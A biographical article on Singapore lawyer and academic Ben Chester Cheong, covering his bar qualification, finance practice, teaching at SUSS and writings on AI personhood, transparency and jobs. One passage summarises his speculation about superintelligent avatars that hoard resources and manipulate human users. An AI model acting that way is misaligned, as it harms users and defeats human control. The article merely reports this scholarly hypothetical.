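# Ben Chester Cheong: legal career, law teaching at the Singapore University of Social Sciences and the path to writing on AI

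## Legal education and work in law firms

Ben Chester Cheong is a Singaporean lawyer and legal academic who writes on company law, sustainability and technology, including artificial intelligence. He has lectured in law at the Singapore University of Social Sciences (SUSS) since December 2018, and in 2026 he also became counsel at the law firm Rajah & Tann Singapore. He holds a doctorate from the University of Cambridge.

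Most public information about Cheong's training comes from profiles on the websites of institutions he works for. The fullest is the Singapore University of Social Sciences' *Ben Chester Cheong*, a staff page laid out as a CV. Two others, the University of Reading's *Ben Chester Cheong* and his biography at Rajah & Tann Asia, share whole sentences. He probably supplied the text, so their agreement on a ranking is little more evidence than a single profile would be.

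### Exeter and Cambridge

Cheong studied law at the University of Exeter from 2011 to 2014 and graduated with a first-class LL.B. According to SUSS, his overall mark was the second highest among 241 students. He had the top mark in the Commercial Law module in 2013 and won the Stones Solicitors prize for the best dissertation in 2014. He received a Dean's Commendation in each of his last two years, an award that SUSS says went to fewer than one in forty students.

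He then took the LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law, at Churchill College, Cambridge, and graduated in June 2015. SUSS lists a first in one module, International Commercial Litigation, but no class for the degree as a whole.

### Qualifying in Singapore with a foreign degree

Lim and Ho (2018) explain in *Legal Systems in ASEAN* that Singapore has a "fused" legal profession. Every practising member of the bar is an "advocate and solicitor" and may appear in any court, whereas England divides its lawyers into barristers and solicitors. Graduates of Singapore law schools qualified by passing the Part B examinations and completing a period of practice training. Those with foreign degrees had to meet further requirements first.

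In December 2015, a few months after Cheong left Cambridge, the Singapore Institute of Legal Education (SILE), the statutory body in charge of the bar examinations, published a guide to the overseas route, *5 Steps to Qualifying for Admission to the Singapore Bar*. The steps were, in order, a recognised law degree, six months of "relevant legal training", the Part A examinations, the Part B course and examinations, and six months of practice training.

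Cheong's recognised degree was the one from Exeter. His Cambridge LL.M. could not have counted, because the only Cambridge degree on the official list, SILE's *Qualified Person (Overseas Scheduled Universities)*, is the undergraduate B.A. in law. In February 2015, while he was at Cambridge, the government announced a shorter list in the Ministry of Law's *Government accepts Singapore Institute of Legal Education's recommendations on Overseas Scheduled Universities* (2015). Malay Mail (2015) reported that the list would no longer include eight British law schools, including Exeter, for students starting in 2016/17.

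The cut did not affect people who already had a place. Under rule 8(2) of the *Legal Profession (Qualified Persons) Rules* (2001), on Singapore Statutes Online, an Exeter graduate can still qualify if they gained a place before 1 October 2015 and received the degree before 1 January 2025. Cheong had started in 2011, so he was well within both deadlines. The rule also requires Singapore citizenship or permanent residence and at least lower second class honours.

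It also requires at least six months of relevant legal training within a continuous period of eight months, all after the final examination for the degree. A graduate could do this under a formal training arrangement with a Singapore firm, with a foreign firm, or as the pupil of a British barrister. Cheong trained at a Singapore firm, Shook Lin & Bok, in 2015 and 2016. SUSS gives his job title there as "Relevant Legal Trainee", the term used in the rules.

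Part A, a conversion examination for overseas graduates, does not appear in any of his profiles. SILE held it twice a year, with an optional course of about three months before the spring session. He must have passed it by the middle of 2016 or obtained an exemption from the Minister for Law, because only a "qualified person" may enter the Part B course, and passing Part A is one of the conditions for an overseas graduate to become one. It is probably missing from his CV only because passing a conversion examination is not much of a distinction.

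Part B is the practical stage, which local and overseas graduates take together after a compulsory course that typically ran from July to December. Cheong sat it in 2016. Reading and Rajah & Tann Asia both place him third out of 664 candidates and describe him as the highest-performing Cambridge graduate that year. A single SUSS page lists him as "ranked 3rd" under his qualifications and "joint 3rd (with one other)" under his awards. The second is probably more exact, since nobody has a reason to invent a tie in their own ranking. He earned distinctions in Advanced Corporate Practice, Family Law Practice, and Ethics and Professional Responsibility, and SILE put him on its Commendation List.

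Cheong still had to complete practice training, which meant six months of supervised work in Singapore law, under a contract with a Singapore practice and with SILE's prior approval. He did this in 2017 at Baker McKenzie.Wong & Leow. SUSS lists three successive posts for him at the firm that year, as practice trainee, legal executive and associate. The legal executive post probably covers the time between the end of his training and his call to the bar, the hearing at which a Supreme Court judge admits new lawyers. He became an advocate and solicitor before the end of the year.

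A student could not repeat this route now. The route through Exeter is closed to new entrants, and anyone who passes Part B from the 2024 session onwards is called to the bar before practice training, according to the Ministry of Law's *Infographic on key changes to admission training of lawyers*. Graduates first become a "Lawyer (Non-Practitioner)", a title that carries no right to practise as an advocate and solicitor. To gain that right, they need twelve months of practice training, twice what Cheong served, under the current requirements in SILE's *For Overseas Graduates*.

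### Admission in England and Wales

Cheong's second qualification took much less time. In 2018 he passed the two examinations of the Qualified Lawyers Transfer Scheme, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority of England and Wales then used to admit lawyers from other jurisdictions. One was a multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, and the other was a set of practical exercises in skills such as interviewing, advocacy and drafting. He became a solicitor of England and Wales in 2019.

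By then he had left full-time practice, so he did not have the English title during his years as a finance associate. It does match that work, since parties to international loans in Asia often choose English law for their contracts, and Rajah & Tann Asia includes financings "under English and Singapore law" in his client work.

### Corporate finance at Shook Lin & Bok and Baker McKenzie

Cheong trained in the corporate finance practice of Shook Lin & Bok, a Singapore firm about a century old. He assisted there on mergers and acquisitions and on listings, including some that placed a company's shares on both the Hong Kong exchange and another. He also helped listed companies and financial institutions raise further capital and meet their governance and compliance duties.

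Cheong worked in the finance and projects group at Baker McKenzie.Wong & Leow for almost two years, including his training. The firm is a joint law venture between the American firm Baker McKenzie and a Singapore practice. Lim and Ho describe such a venture as a separate legal entity and the only vehicle through which its foreign member may practise in Singapore. It can advise on foreign law in any area where it is competent, and on Singapore law in permitted areas, which include banking and finance. This combination is useful for cross-border deals, because a single transaction may involve a borrower in Indonesia, a contract under English law and investors in New York.

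Part of his work there was advising lenders and borrowers on bilateral loans, which have one lender, and syndicated loans, in which several banks lend on common terms. Reading and Rajah & Tann Asia both credit him with "loan transactions in excess of US$500 million". The phrase could describe one large loan or the sum of several, and neither profile names a borrower. The figure is the value of the deals, which a trainee or first-year associate would have worked on under more senior lawyers.

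The rest was capital markets work for companies that issued shares or bonds and for the banks that managed the sales. The issuers included Indian, Indonesian and Singaporean multinationals. Many of the offerings relied on two exemptions from registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. These are Rule 144A, for resales to large institutional investors in the United States, and Regulation S, for offers and sales outside the country.

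An Asian company that wants to raise money from American investors without the cost of a registered US offering commonly uses Rule 144A and Regulation S together. Banks buy the securities from the company, then sell some to American institutions under Rule 144A and the rest to investors outside the United States under Regulation S. Much of the lawyers' work goes into the offering document, which investors rely on in place of a registered prospectus, and into the restrictions on who may buy and resell the securities.

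Cheong also worked on liability management, in which a company tries to change its existing debts. The company may offer to buy back its bonds for cash (a tender offer), offer bondholders new securities for their old ones (an exchange offer), or ask them to agree to different terms (a consent solicitation). Rajah & Tann Asia mentions convertible bonds, which the holder can turn into shares, in connection with this work.

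He left for SUSS in 2018, at most two years after his call to the bar. According to Lim and Ho, a new lawyer must be employed in a Singapore practice for at least three years before becoming a partner or practising alone, and he left before reaching that minimum. Rajah & Tann Asia introduces him as an academic and lawyer with "approximately 10 years' experience", and he taught for most of those years.

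### Return to practice at RHTLaw Asia

In September 2020, while still a lecturer, Cheong joined RHTLaw Asia as of counsel, a title for a lawyer who has a senior or advisory role at a firm without being a partner. In an election statement for the Asia Pacific Institute of Experts, a professional society, he described himself as a "consultant lawyer" at the firm (APIEx (2023)), which suggests a looser arrangement than ordinary employment. RHTLaw used "Of Counsel" when it announced his visiting fellowship at Reading, in a notice that CEO Insights Asia ran as *Ben Chester Cheong of RHTLaw Appointed Visiting Fellow at University of Reading*. According to the notice, RHTLaw hoped that having an academic at the firm would give it credibility with clients and make recruiting easier.

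Cheong worked on transactions at Baker McKenzie, then moved to RHTLaw's financial services regulatory practice. Clients of such a practice are typically financial businesses that need to know which licences they must hold and what they must do to keep them.

Rajah & Tann Asia lists regulatory work by Cheong for several companies on "digital token platforms and products" and names four Singapore statutes. The Payment Services Act licenses businesses that deal in payment tokens such as bitcoin or run exchanges for them. If a token works like a share, a bond or a unit in a fund, the Securities and Futures Act applies, and a firm that advises people on such investments may come under the Financial Advisers Act. The Financial Services and Markets Act extends to token businesses that operate from Singapore but serve customers abroad. A lawyer for a token platform therefore has to start by working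 out what rights the token gives its holder, because those rights determine which of these statutes apply, and more than one can.

The firm does not date this work. Parliament passed the Payment Services Act in 2019 and the Financial Services and Markets Act in 2022, so any advice he gave under either Act must have come after his return to practice, probably in RHTLaw's regulatory group. He was publishing on blockchain, the technology behind most tokens, from January 2021. His client work and writing therefore overlapped, but the profiles don't show which led to the other.

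### Rajah & Tann Singapore

Cheong left RHTLaw in 2026, when Rajah & Tann Singapore appointed him counsel in its sustainability practice. In its announcement, the firm credited him with experience in environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, regulatory compliance and sustainable finance.

His biography on the firm's website has six entries for client work, covering loans, securities offerings, debt restructurings, financial regulation, listings and general corporate compliance. None mentions sustainability, although some of the lending or compliance work may have involved it. His academic work is stronger evidence of his expertise in sustainability. His doctoral research dealt with company law and corporate environmental sustainability, and nearly all of the thirteen publications listed on the same page concern climate change, carbon markets or the environmental duties of companies.

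## Law teaching and academic career at SUSS

Cheong left practice for a law school whose main purpose is to train family and criminal lawyers. Those fields are very different from the loans and bond issues he had worked on at Baker McKenzie. The school had admitted its first students only the year before he arrived.

### The School of Law

Lawyers in Singapore have traditionally tended to choose commercial work, leaving a shortage in criminal and family law, according to *SUSS Dialogue Session* (2026), a notice for prospective students from the Singapore University of Social Sciences (SUSS). A government steering committee began work on a specialist law school in November 2013 and reported in February 2016. The government accepted its recommendations in full, the Ministry of Law announced in *Singapore’s Third Law School to Accept Students from 2017* (2016). The school opened in 2017 at UniSIM,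 which became SUSS the same year.

The committee wanted at least 80% of the students to be mature people with work experience, such as paralegals, law enforcement officers and social workers. The Ministry of Law explained that practitioners had advised that a lawyer needs maturity and life experience to last in family or criminal practice. The plan was for 50 to 60 students in the first year and eventually 75.

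Students can take a Bachelor of Laws (LL.B.) over four to six years or, if they already have a degree in another subject, a Juris Doctor (J.D.) over three to six. The committee also recommended a six-month practicum of hands-on legal work. Students must take courses in social services and forensic science, and the school concentrates on core areas of law "rather than the academic areas such as jurisprudence". In *Join us at Singapore University of Social Sciences School of Law!*, the first dean, Leslie Chew, told applicants that graduates would immediately be able to apply what they had learnt.

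Singapore University of Social Sciences' *Admission Criteria* limits applications to Singapore citizens and permanent residents. The LL.B. is open to people with A-levels, a local polytechnic diploma or an equivalent qualification, while J.D. applicants need a bachelor's degree and substantial work experience. All applicants take the LNAT, an aptitude test that several British law schools use. The school then interviews eligible applicants and looks for evidence of commitment to criminal and family practice.

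A corporate lawyer's expertise is relevant there because a divorce can depend on the value of shares in a family company or on who really owns a house held in trust, and many criminal cases involve companies. Cheong wrote about this overlap in a 2022 article with Nicole Er on oppression claims in family businesses, in which minority shareholders claim that those in control have treated them unfairly. One of his earliest publications, from 2015, was about a child protection case in the UK Supreme Court.

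### Modules

Cheong has taught five modules at SUSS and one on the Part B course for the Singapore bar. Most of the dates below come from his 2023 election statement for APIEx, the professional society, and "from" marks a role he still held at that time.

| Module | Role | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and Trusts | Designed the syllabus and materials | 2018–2019 |
| Equity and Trusts | Tutor | From 2023 |
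| Law of Business Organisations | Course convenor | 2018 or 2019 to 2023 |
| Contract and Civil Litigation | Tutor | From 2020 |
| Legal Methods and Singapore Legal System | Teacher | 2020–2022 |
| Mediation Advocacy | Teacher | 2022 |
| Advanced Corporate Practice (Part B) | Facilitator | From 2022 |

His main responsibility was Law of Business Organisations, a compulsory module on partnerships, companies and corporate insolvency. As course convenor, he was in charge of its content and running. His APIEx statement gives 2019 as his first year in the role, while Rajah & Tann and the universities of Reading and Cambridge all give 2018, in nearly identical wording. He joined SUSS in December 2018, so he may have become convenor that month and first run the course in 2019.

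Equity and Trusts deals largely with property that one person holds for the benefit of another. Cheong wrote its syllabus, course guide and study units around the time he joined, when the school was still building its curriculum. This was an unusual responsibility for someone new to university teaching. He did not become a tutor on the module until 2023.

Contract and Civil Litigation appears from its title to combine contract law with the procedure for suing over contracts. Many law schools teach the two separately, and combining them fits SUSS's emphasis on practice. Some of Cheong's profiles call the module simply "Contract Law". Legal Methods and Singapore Legal System is an introductory module on how to find and use legal sources and how Singapore's courts and legislation work.

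The Mediation Advocacy module covers representing a client in mediation, where a neutral person helps the two sides reach a settlement. Cheong became an accredited mediator with the Singapore International Mediation Institute in 2021, the year before he taught the module.

The Part B module, Advanced Corporate Practice, was closest to Cheong's own practice. He had earned a distinction in it in 2016 and helped teach it in 2022. According to a profile at Cambridge's Conservation Research Institute, he "previously served" as a facilitator, so he had apparently stopped by the time he was a doctoral student there.

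### Writing about teaching

Cheong had been a lecturer for little more than a year when the COVID-19 pandemic forced universities to teach online. In December 2020, the website The Post-Pandemic University published his short piece about the experience, "Teaching Law in a Lockdown". A year later, he presented the paper "Teaching law online to adult learners in a pandemic – a Singapore experience" at eLearning Forum Asia, a conference hosted by an Indonesian university.

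His longest work on the subject is a thirteen-page article, "Teaching and engaging adult law learners in a Singapore business law class", published in the *Asian Journal of Legal Education* in 2023. The title no longer mentions the pandemic and puts more emphasis on adult learners. Teaching them is the more lasting challenge at SUSS, because mature students will make up most of its law classes whether they meet online or in person.

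The subtitle of the 2023 article describes it as "a reflection of legal teaching strategies". In a reflection, a common form of writing about education, teachers describe what they did with a class and consider how it went. Reflections can give other teachers practical detail that a survey would miss. But they are weak evidence that a method works, because the same person usually chooses the method, teaches the class and judges the result. If the students do well, the cause may be the method, the teacher's enthusiasm or the students' own motivation.

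Someone who goes back to university at a school like SUSS in mid-career, after an aptitude test and an interview, has already shown more commitment than many school-leavers. A teacher would need to compare similar classes taught in different ways to separate the effect of a method from the effect of the students' motivation. Even then, the findings might not apply to eighteen-year-olds at another university.

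### Teaching awards and permanent status

SUSS gave Cheong a university-level teaching award in 2021 and another in 2022. His profiles use two names for each, so the two awards can easily be mistaken for four. SUSS lists them as the SUSS Award for Teaching Excellence, with an "Honourable Mention" in 2021 and "Winner" in 2022. Reading, Cambridge and Rajah & Tann call the first the Excellence in Teaching Award and the second the Outstanding Teaching Award. The SUSS names are older and more informative, because they show that he was a runner-up in 2021 and won in 2022.

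According to the same three profiles, he received both awards "within 2+ years" of joining. This is correct for the 2021 award, but he had been at SUSS for more than three years when he received the 2022 one.

He also obtained a permanent position in 2021. Rajah & Tann describes this as "permanent status (tenure)", while Reading says he has a "permanent contract". Academic tenure usually follows a review of research and gives strong protection against dismissal, whereas a permanent contract may simply have no end date.

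"Permanent contract" is probably the safer description. Tenure-track posts in Singapore normally go to people with doctorates, and Cheong did not have one in 2021. His SUSS publication list also shows only one academic journal article between his appointment and the end of that year, alongside blog posts, newspaper columns and a piece in the Law Society's magazine. Most of his journal articles came later, so teaching probably counted for more than research in the decision to keep him.

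### The MOE-START scholarship

In August 2024 Cheong received an overseas PhD scholarship from the Ministry of Education under the Singapore Teaching and Academic Research Talent scheme (MOE-START). The scheme supports Singaporeans who want academic careers at the country's autonomous universities, which include SUSS. It had supported 237 people since 2015, according to the Ministry's *28 Young Singaporeans Receive Awards to Pursue Careers in Academia and Research* (2024).

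Cheong was one of ten people to receive the overseas PhD scholarship that year. The Ministry of Education's *About START and the 2024 START Award Recipients* (2024) pairs four of them with Nanyang Technological University, five with the National University of Singapore (NUS) and only Cheong with SUSS. None of the eighteen people who received other START awards that year was paired with SUSS.

Reading describes him as the inaugural MOE-START scholar "at SUSS", which is more plausible than Rajah & Tann's description of his award as the "inaugural" MOE-START overseas PhD scholarship. The scheme was holding its tenth award ceremony, so his award can't have been its first.

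The scholarship lasts up to five years and can cover a salary or stipend, living allowances abroad, airfares, compulsory fees, and grants for conferences and fieldwork. The ministry and the paired university each pay half. In return, scholars must go back to that university as faculty members for a fixed period, called a bond. For most recipients this leads to a first academic job. Cheong already had a permanent one, so SUSS was paying half the cost of a doctorate for an existing member of staff and securing his return.

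### Doctoral research and fellowships

Cheong did his doctorate in Cambridge's Department of Land Economy, which combines law and economics with the study of land and the environment. The university lists his supervisor as Jorge E. Viñuales, a specialist in environmental law, and describes his subject as the intersection of sustainability law and company law, "with a focus on climate justice".

NUS Law's *New Publications by APCEL's Associate Academic Fellow, Ben Chester Cheong* (2025) summarises two articles he published that year. In the *Journal of Environmental Law* he argues that UK company law should incorporate intergenerational equity, the principle that people alive now owe something to future generations. In *Transnational Environmental Law* he discusses a difficulty with putting that principle into law. Legal positivism holds, roughly, that what counts as law depends on what institutions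 such as legislatures and courts have laid down, not on whether it is just. On this view, a moral duty to future generations, however strong, becomes a legal duty only when an institution makes it one.

Under UK company law, directors owe their duties to the company, and shareholders can sometimes sue on its behalf. People who will be born in 2080 hold no shares and cannot bring a claim, even if a decision this year to build a coal plant will affect them. Directors must have regard to the long term and the environment, but only as part of promoting the company's success for its members. A stronger duty would require deciding who could enforce it and how a court would weigh the interests of people not yet born against those of present shareholders.

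Legal positivism, a central topic in jurisprudence, is not closely related to the teaching at SUSS, where the law school prioritises core subjects and practical training over jurisprudence. Cheong's company law module is the clearest link between his teaching and his research.

Cheong has also held three research affiliations outside SUSS. He became a centre researcher at the Cambridge Centre for Environment, Energy and Natural Resource Governance in April 2024 and a visiting fellow at the University of Reading's School of Law in November 2024. By April 2025 he was an associate academic fellow at the Asia-Pacific Centre for Environmental Law at NUS. Titles like these usually connect a scholar to a research group without making them a regular member of its teaching staff. Two of the three affiliations are with centres that work on environmental law, which closely fits his doctorate.

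He joined the Cambridge centre, which is part of the Department of Land Economy, four months before the scholarship, so he had probably begun the doctorate before August 2024. An earlier start would also explain how he could finish by 2026, since a full-time Cambridge PhD normally takes at least three years.

Rajah & Tann still described him as a "Ph.D. Candidate" in June 2026. By August, Rajah & Tann Asia had added "Dr." to his name, listed the Ph.D. among his qualifications and put the description of his research into the past tense, apparently to reflect a completed degree. Cambridge's profiles call him a PhD candidate, but this is weak evidence that he has not finished, because the profiles are out of date. They still place him at RHTLaw, which he left in 2026, and list just over 100 citations, compared with more than 880 on the firm's page. The August version of the firm's page still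 lists him as a law lecturer at SUSS.

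## How he came to write on technology and AI

Cheong was writing about AI by 2021, well before he began his doctorate. He does not appear to have explained why he took up the subject, but he seems to have reached it through company law. His first article on AI applies company law to a new kind of entity and cites his own earlier work on companies.

### From company cases to blockchain

In his first two years as a lecturer, Cheong mostly wrote short notes on company law. The Singapore University of Social Sciences lists a January 2019 note on clauses about appointing directors and a July 2020 note, written with Poh Chee Eng, on claims by mistreated minority shareholders. In June 2020 he wrote a post for the Oxford Business Law Blog on one-man companies and "corporate attribution".

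Attribution matters because a company has no mind of its own. When a legal rule depends on what a company knew or intended, a court has to decide whose knowledge or intention counts. Even when one person owns and runs the company, the answer can change with the rule. If a sole director cheats customers, a court will usually treat the company as knowing about it, but it may refuse to if he steals from the company, because his knowledge could otherwise defeat the company's claim against him.

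In January 2021 Cheong and Harry Kishen wrote in the *Singapore Law Gazette* about the legal risks of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement. Later that year he published a twenty-page article on legal personhood for AI in the journal *SN Social Sciences*, citing both the smart contracts piece and the post on one-man companies.

Cheong also cited *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by computer programs. The court had to decide whose state of mind mattered, and it was able to look at what the programmer knew because the software did only what he had programmed it to do. In 2022 Cheong argued that if a program had learnt its own way of trading, there would be no relevant human mind to examine, as there is in a company, and it would be unfair to blame the original programmer.

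His regulatory work at RHTLaw may also have influenced him. In 2022 he wrote about digital assets roughly every two months, for newspapers, the legal press and an academic journal. He began in January with the regulation of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are blockchain records of ownership of a digital item. He then wrote about blockchain marriages, blockchain conveyancing, avatars, shareholder voting by blockchain and the recovery of stolen NFTs. That autumn he also wrote about what people can do when a cloud storage company or other service provider exposes their data. He continued to write about data breaches and crypto assets in 2023 and 2024.

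He always wrote about other subjects as well as technology. In the same year he wrote about withdrawn job offers, China's "common prosperity" policy and whether to punish parents when their children misbehave. According to his profile at Cambridge's Conservation Research Institute, he has published on "most law and legal policy topics", a slight exaggeration. In many of these pieces he examines what existing law can do about something in the news, and from 2022 much of the news was about technology.

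In the introduction to *The Rise of AI Avatars* (2024), Cheong explains his return to AI by pointing to the progress of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, since his 2022 article on avatars. He thought that more capable and autonomous avatars would make it harder to say which person or company was responsible for their actions. A handbook chapter covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) followed in 2025.

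### Legal personhood and who pays

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans have it, and the law also gives it to companies, so they can own buildings, sign contracts and be sued. A state could probably give some form of it to AI systems as well, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), an article on the history of legal personality. It is harder to say what that would achieve.

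For a company, the main effect of legal personality is that its debts are its own. The House of Lords established this in 1897 in *Salomon v Salomon*. Salomon had sold his boot business to a company that he controlled, and when it failed he did not have to pay its creditors. The exception is veil-piercing, where a court looks past the company's separate personality and holds the people behind it liable. In *Gilford Motor v Horne* (1933), a former managing director had promised not to solicit his old firm's customers, then set up a company to solicit them for him. The court ordered both him and the company to stop.

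Cheong's 2021 article applies these ideas to AI. He discusses whether AI systems should have rights and obligations like those of a legal person, and compares how they might acquire them with how a company is incorporated. He then imagines a company that has replaced its whole board with an AI director, and explores whether a court could look past the company and hold the AI liable, particularly for fraud or crime. He cites a 2014 news report about a venture capital firm that had named an algorithm to its board. Singapore's Companies Act requires directors to be human, so appointing an AI director would require new legislation.

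Suppose an investment company has an AI director that is a legal person but owns nothing. The AI makes a series of reckless trades, a client loses $2 million and the company goes bust. The client persuades a court to look past the company and hold the AI liable, but she still gets nothing because the AI has no assets. To recover her loss, she needs a claim against somebody who can pay, such as the company's owners or the AI's developer.

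In his 2022 article in the *International Cybersecurity Law Review*, Cheong discussed legal claims against users of the metaverse, a proposed network of virtual worlds in which avatars represent people. He suggested that avatars could become legal persons by registration, much as companies do, and that courts could disregard an avatar's legal personality when its user hid behind it. In one of his examples, a court could hold a user liable for having an avatar sell lessons for bitcoin and withdrawing the money without ever intending to provide the lessons.

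Veil-piercing works well against a swindler, but a swindler would be liable for fraud even if avatars had no legal personality. It helps the investment company's client much less if the owners honestly trusted their AI. Courts don't make shareholders pay simply because a company can't, and Cheong notes that British and Singapore courts have become more reluctant to pierce the veil. Veil-piercing is therefore more useful when a person has used an AI as a front than when the AI has done something nobody intended, even though unintended behaviour is Cheong's main reason for considering personhood.

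He considered a case in which an AI-enabled avatar learns bad behaviour from another avatar and orders heroin for delivery in the real world, which its user could not reasonably have foreseen. If the user knew nothing about the order, a court that looked past the avatar to its user would find no guilty mind.

The client might do better with another precedent that Cheong cited in 2021. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held a parent company liable to a man who had developed asbestosis while working for its subsidiary. Without piercing the veil, the court found that the parent itself owed him a duty of care because it had taken on some responsibility for safety at the subsidiary. Whether or not the AI was a legal person, the client could argue by analogy that the owners or the developer owed her a duty to supervise it.

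Other scholars have objected to AI personhood on the same financial grounds. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* is about whether there is any good reason for personhood, and one of its conclusions is that it would mainly cap liability. Personhood need not change who bears the cost of a robot or when victims receive compensation. A robot that earns nothing would need someone else to fund it, and that person could limit their losses to whatever they put in.

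European lawmakers have also moved away from legal personhood for AI. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* recounts how the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons" in 2017, then declared in 2020 that there was no need to give new digital technologies legal personality. One reason was that civil liability means little unless the person who bears it has assets.

Cheong partly addressed this in his 2022 article, where he proposed that legislation should set a minimum amount of capital for every registered avatar, and a higher one for the virtual shops, schools and workplaces that avatars use. A victim would then have at least some money to claim. This goes further than the company law he was borrowing from, since a Singapore company can be set up with one dollar of share capital. But the minimum would be hard to set. If it were $10,000, the client with the $2 million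 loss would still recover almost nothing, and if it were $2 million, few people could afford an avatar. Compulsory insurance might work better because it spreads the cost of rare large losses, but an insurer could cover the owner of an AI just as easily as the AI itself.

By 2024 Cheong was more cautious. In the AI avatars article, he acknowledged that making sure an AI could pay for the harm it caused was a significant practical problem, and he reported the objection that personhood for machines could weaken the foundations of human rights. He set out two alternatives. Under strict liability, an avatar's creators or operators would pay for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault. Under "distributed responsibility", everyone who contributed would share the cost, including developers, data providers, operators and perhaps users, though a victim might then have to pursue several parties.

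He did not choose between these and personhood, and expected the law to need a combination. One option he described was a tiered system that would give more autonomous avatars more rights and duties than simple ones. Tiers would help a court decide what an avatar may do, but would not give it any money. The most autonomous avatars would need the most money because they could do the most damage.

The article later moves far from company law, in a section on a "sci-fi future". Cheong imagines superintelligent avatars that run the metaverse according to their own goals, and considers the danger that they would hoard resources or manipulate human users. A right to sue such an avatar would be of little use if the avatar also controlled the virtual world where it held its assets.

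### Transparency and accountability

Cheong's other AI article of 2024, *Transparency and accountability in AI systems*, is about systems already in use. *Frontiers in Human Dynamics* published it in July as a "perspective". It is a narrative literature review, which surveys a field broadly without the strict protocol of a systematic review. Cheong searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for work published from 2016 to 2024. He does not say how many articles he found or rejected, and he collected no data of his own.

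He sorted the literature into four themes:

- technical approaches
- legal and regulatory frameworks
- ethical and societal considerations
- interdisciplinary and multi-stakeholder approaches

The technical theme covers methods for explaining an AI's decisions and for auditing it. Cheong illustrates why explanations matter with a lawsuit by Houston teachers against their school district, which had used software to rate their performance. The teachers argued that they could not challenge their ratings because nobody had adequately explained them, and the district settled. One method of explanation, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates a complicated one on cases similar to the one being explained. If a bank's system has refused someone a loan, for example, LIME can estimate which facts about the applicant counted most. This is an approximation, so it may not match what the system did.

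The legal theme has the most detail, as one would expect from a lawyer. One case is that of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison based partly on a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he could not test the accuracy of a proprietary program, but he was less successful than the Houston teachers. The state's supreme court upheld the program's use because the score was only one factor in the sentence.

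The two remaining themes are more general. Under ethics, Cheong discusses fairness and public trust, including the view that too much information can confuse people. He suggests giving ordinary users a short overview and experts a detailed explanation. Under the multi-stakeholder theme, he considers public participation in AI policy and the risk that large technology companies will dominate it.

He mainly recommends regular bias audits by independent third parties, public reports on the fairness of AI systems, and clear ways for people to seek redress. He also wants oversight bodies with the expertise and legal powers to investigate. For companies that want to protect trade secrets, he suggests giving auditors access under confidentiality agreements.

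Confidential audits would deal with only part of the problem in the Loomis case. An auditor with thousands of COMPAS scores could find out whether the program scored one racial group more harshly than another. That would not tell Loomis whether his own score was wrong, so he would still need an explanation and somewhere to appeal. Audits can also be difficult because, as Cheong himself mentions, testing for racial bias often requires data on race, which some anti-discrimination laws forbid organisations to collect.

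When scholars disagree, he usually recommends combining their positions. For instance, some think existing discrimination law can deal with AI and others want new rules for it, and he recommends both. The article is therefore more useful as a guide to the debate than as a plan, because a government that could fund only one recommendation would not learn which to try first. His recommendations are still easier to put into practice than personhood, since they place duties on companies and public bodies that already exist.

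### Newspaper articles

Cheong has been more willing to take sides in newspapers. In 2023 he wrote a column headlined "Don't fear AI. Tax its use and redistribute gains to people". He had some background in tax, having written an article with Vincent Ooi that year on tax avoidance through personal service companies. The idea rests on the premise that AI may make a country richer while leaving some of its people worse off. But a tax on use is a blunt remedy, because it would fall on a hospital that uses AI to read more scans as well as on a bank that uses it to cut staff. A tax on profits would be closer to the gains he wanted to share, though multinationals are good at moving profits elsewhere.

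In 2024 he wrote about scams that use deepfakes, which are AI-generated video or audio of real people. Two years earlier, in his work on avatars, he had considered a similar scenario in which a thief takes over another person's avatar and pretends to be them.

*For Singapore, the AI revolution is coming just in time*, Cheong's article for *The Straits Times* of 12 August 2025, is about jobs. The Singapore bank DBS had announced that it would not renew 4,000 contract roles over three years because of AI. Cheong compared the resulting worry with the fear of office computers in the 1990s. He argued that travel websites had replaced travel agents but created work for web developers, and that spreadsheets had freed financial analysts for harder problems. Thirty years later, Singapore had nearly full employment and record wages.

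The comparison is reasonable evidence that a labour market can recover from a new technology. It doesn't show much about what happened to the typists and filing clerks, who did not necessarily become web developers. It also holds only if AI, like spreadsheets, leaves enough work that people do better than it can. Cheong wrote that "every major technological revolution follows the same pattern", but there have been only a few such revolutions, and none of the earlier machines could do such a wide range of office work.

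Two days later, in the same newspaper, the columnist Ravi Velloor (2025) called Cheong's op-ed "optimistic" in *The Truth About AI: Firms Will Profit, Workers Will Lose Jobs*. Velloor did not reject Cheong's view of Singapore, which he thought would probably escape the worst and might even thrive, but he worried about other countries. If AI put people out of work there, they would buy and travel less, and Singapore's trade would suffer however well its own workers adapted. This is a serious gap in Cheong's case, because Singapore depends too heavily on trade to rely on domestic adaptation alone.

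Cheong was more worried by 19 March 2026, when *The Business Times* published his article "AI may reshape the labour market, but the deeper disruption is in education". He feared that graduates would lack the judgement to recognise when AI had given them bad information. The previous August, he had argued that people adapt by moving to work that complements a new technology. Checking an AI's output is an obvious example of such work, but a law graduate who had used AI to summarise every case on the course might struggle to notice when it had got one wrong.

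As well as practising law and writing about generative AI, he sits on the Gen AI Committee of the Law Society of Singapore, the professional body for the country's practising lawyers.

### AI as a share of his publications

The Singapore University of Social Sciences lists "Artificial Intelligence Law" among Cheong's areas of interest, but AI is a small part of his academic work. In June 2026 his staff page listed 30 peer-reviewed articles. Three of them, the 2021 article on personhood and the two from 2024, have "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title. Ten have titles about climate change or sustainability.

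Counting by title leaves out the 2022 article on avatars, which discusses AI at some length. Including it would bring the total on AI to four, still fewer than half the number on climate and sustainability. The gap is wider in his recent work. The thirteen newest articles on the list include nine on climate or sustainability and two on AI.

The page's list of newspaper commentaries stops at April 2025, so it omits the op-ed that Velloor discussed. It may also be missing some academic work from that year. The citation total on Rajah & Tann Asia's page covers everything he has written, so it cannot be used to measure the influence of his AI articles.
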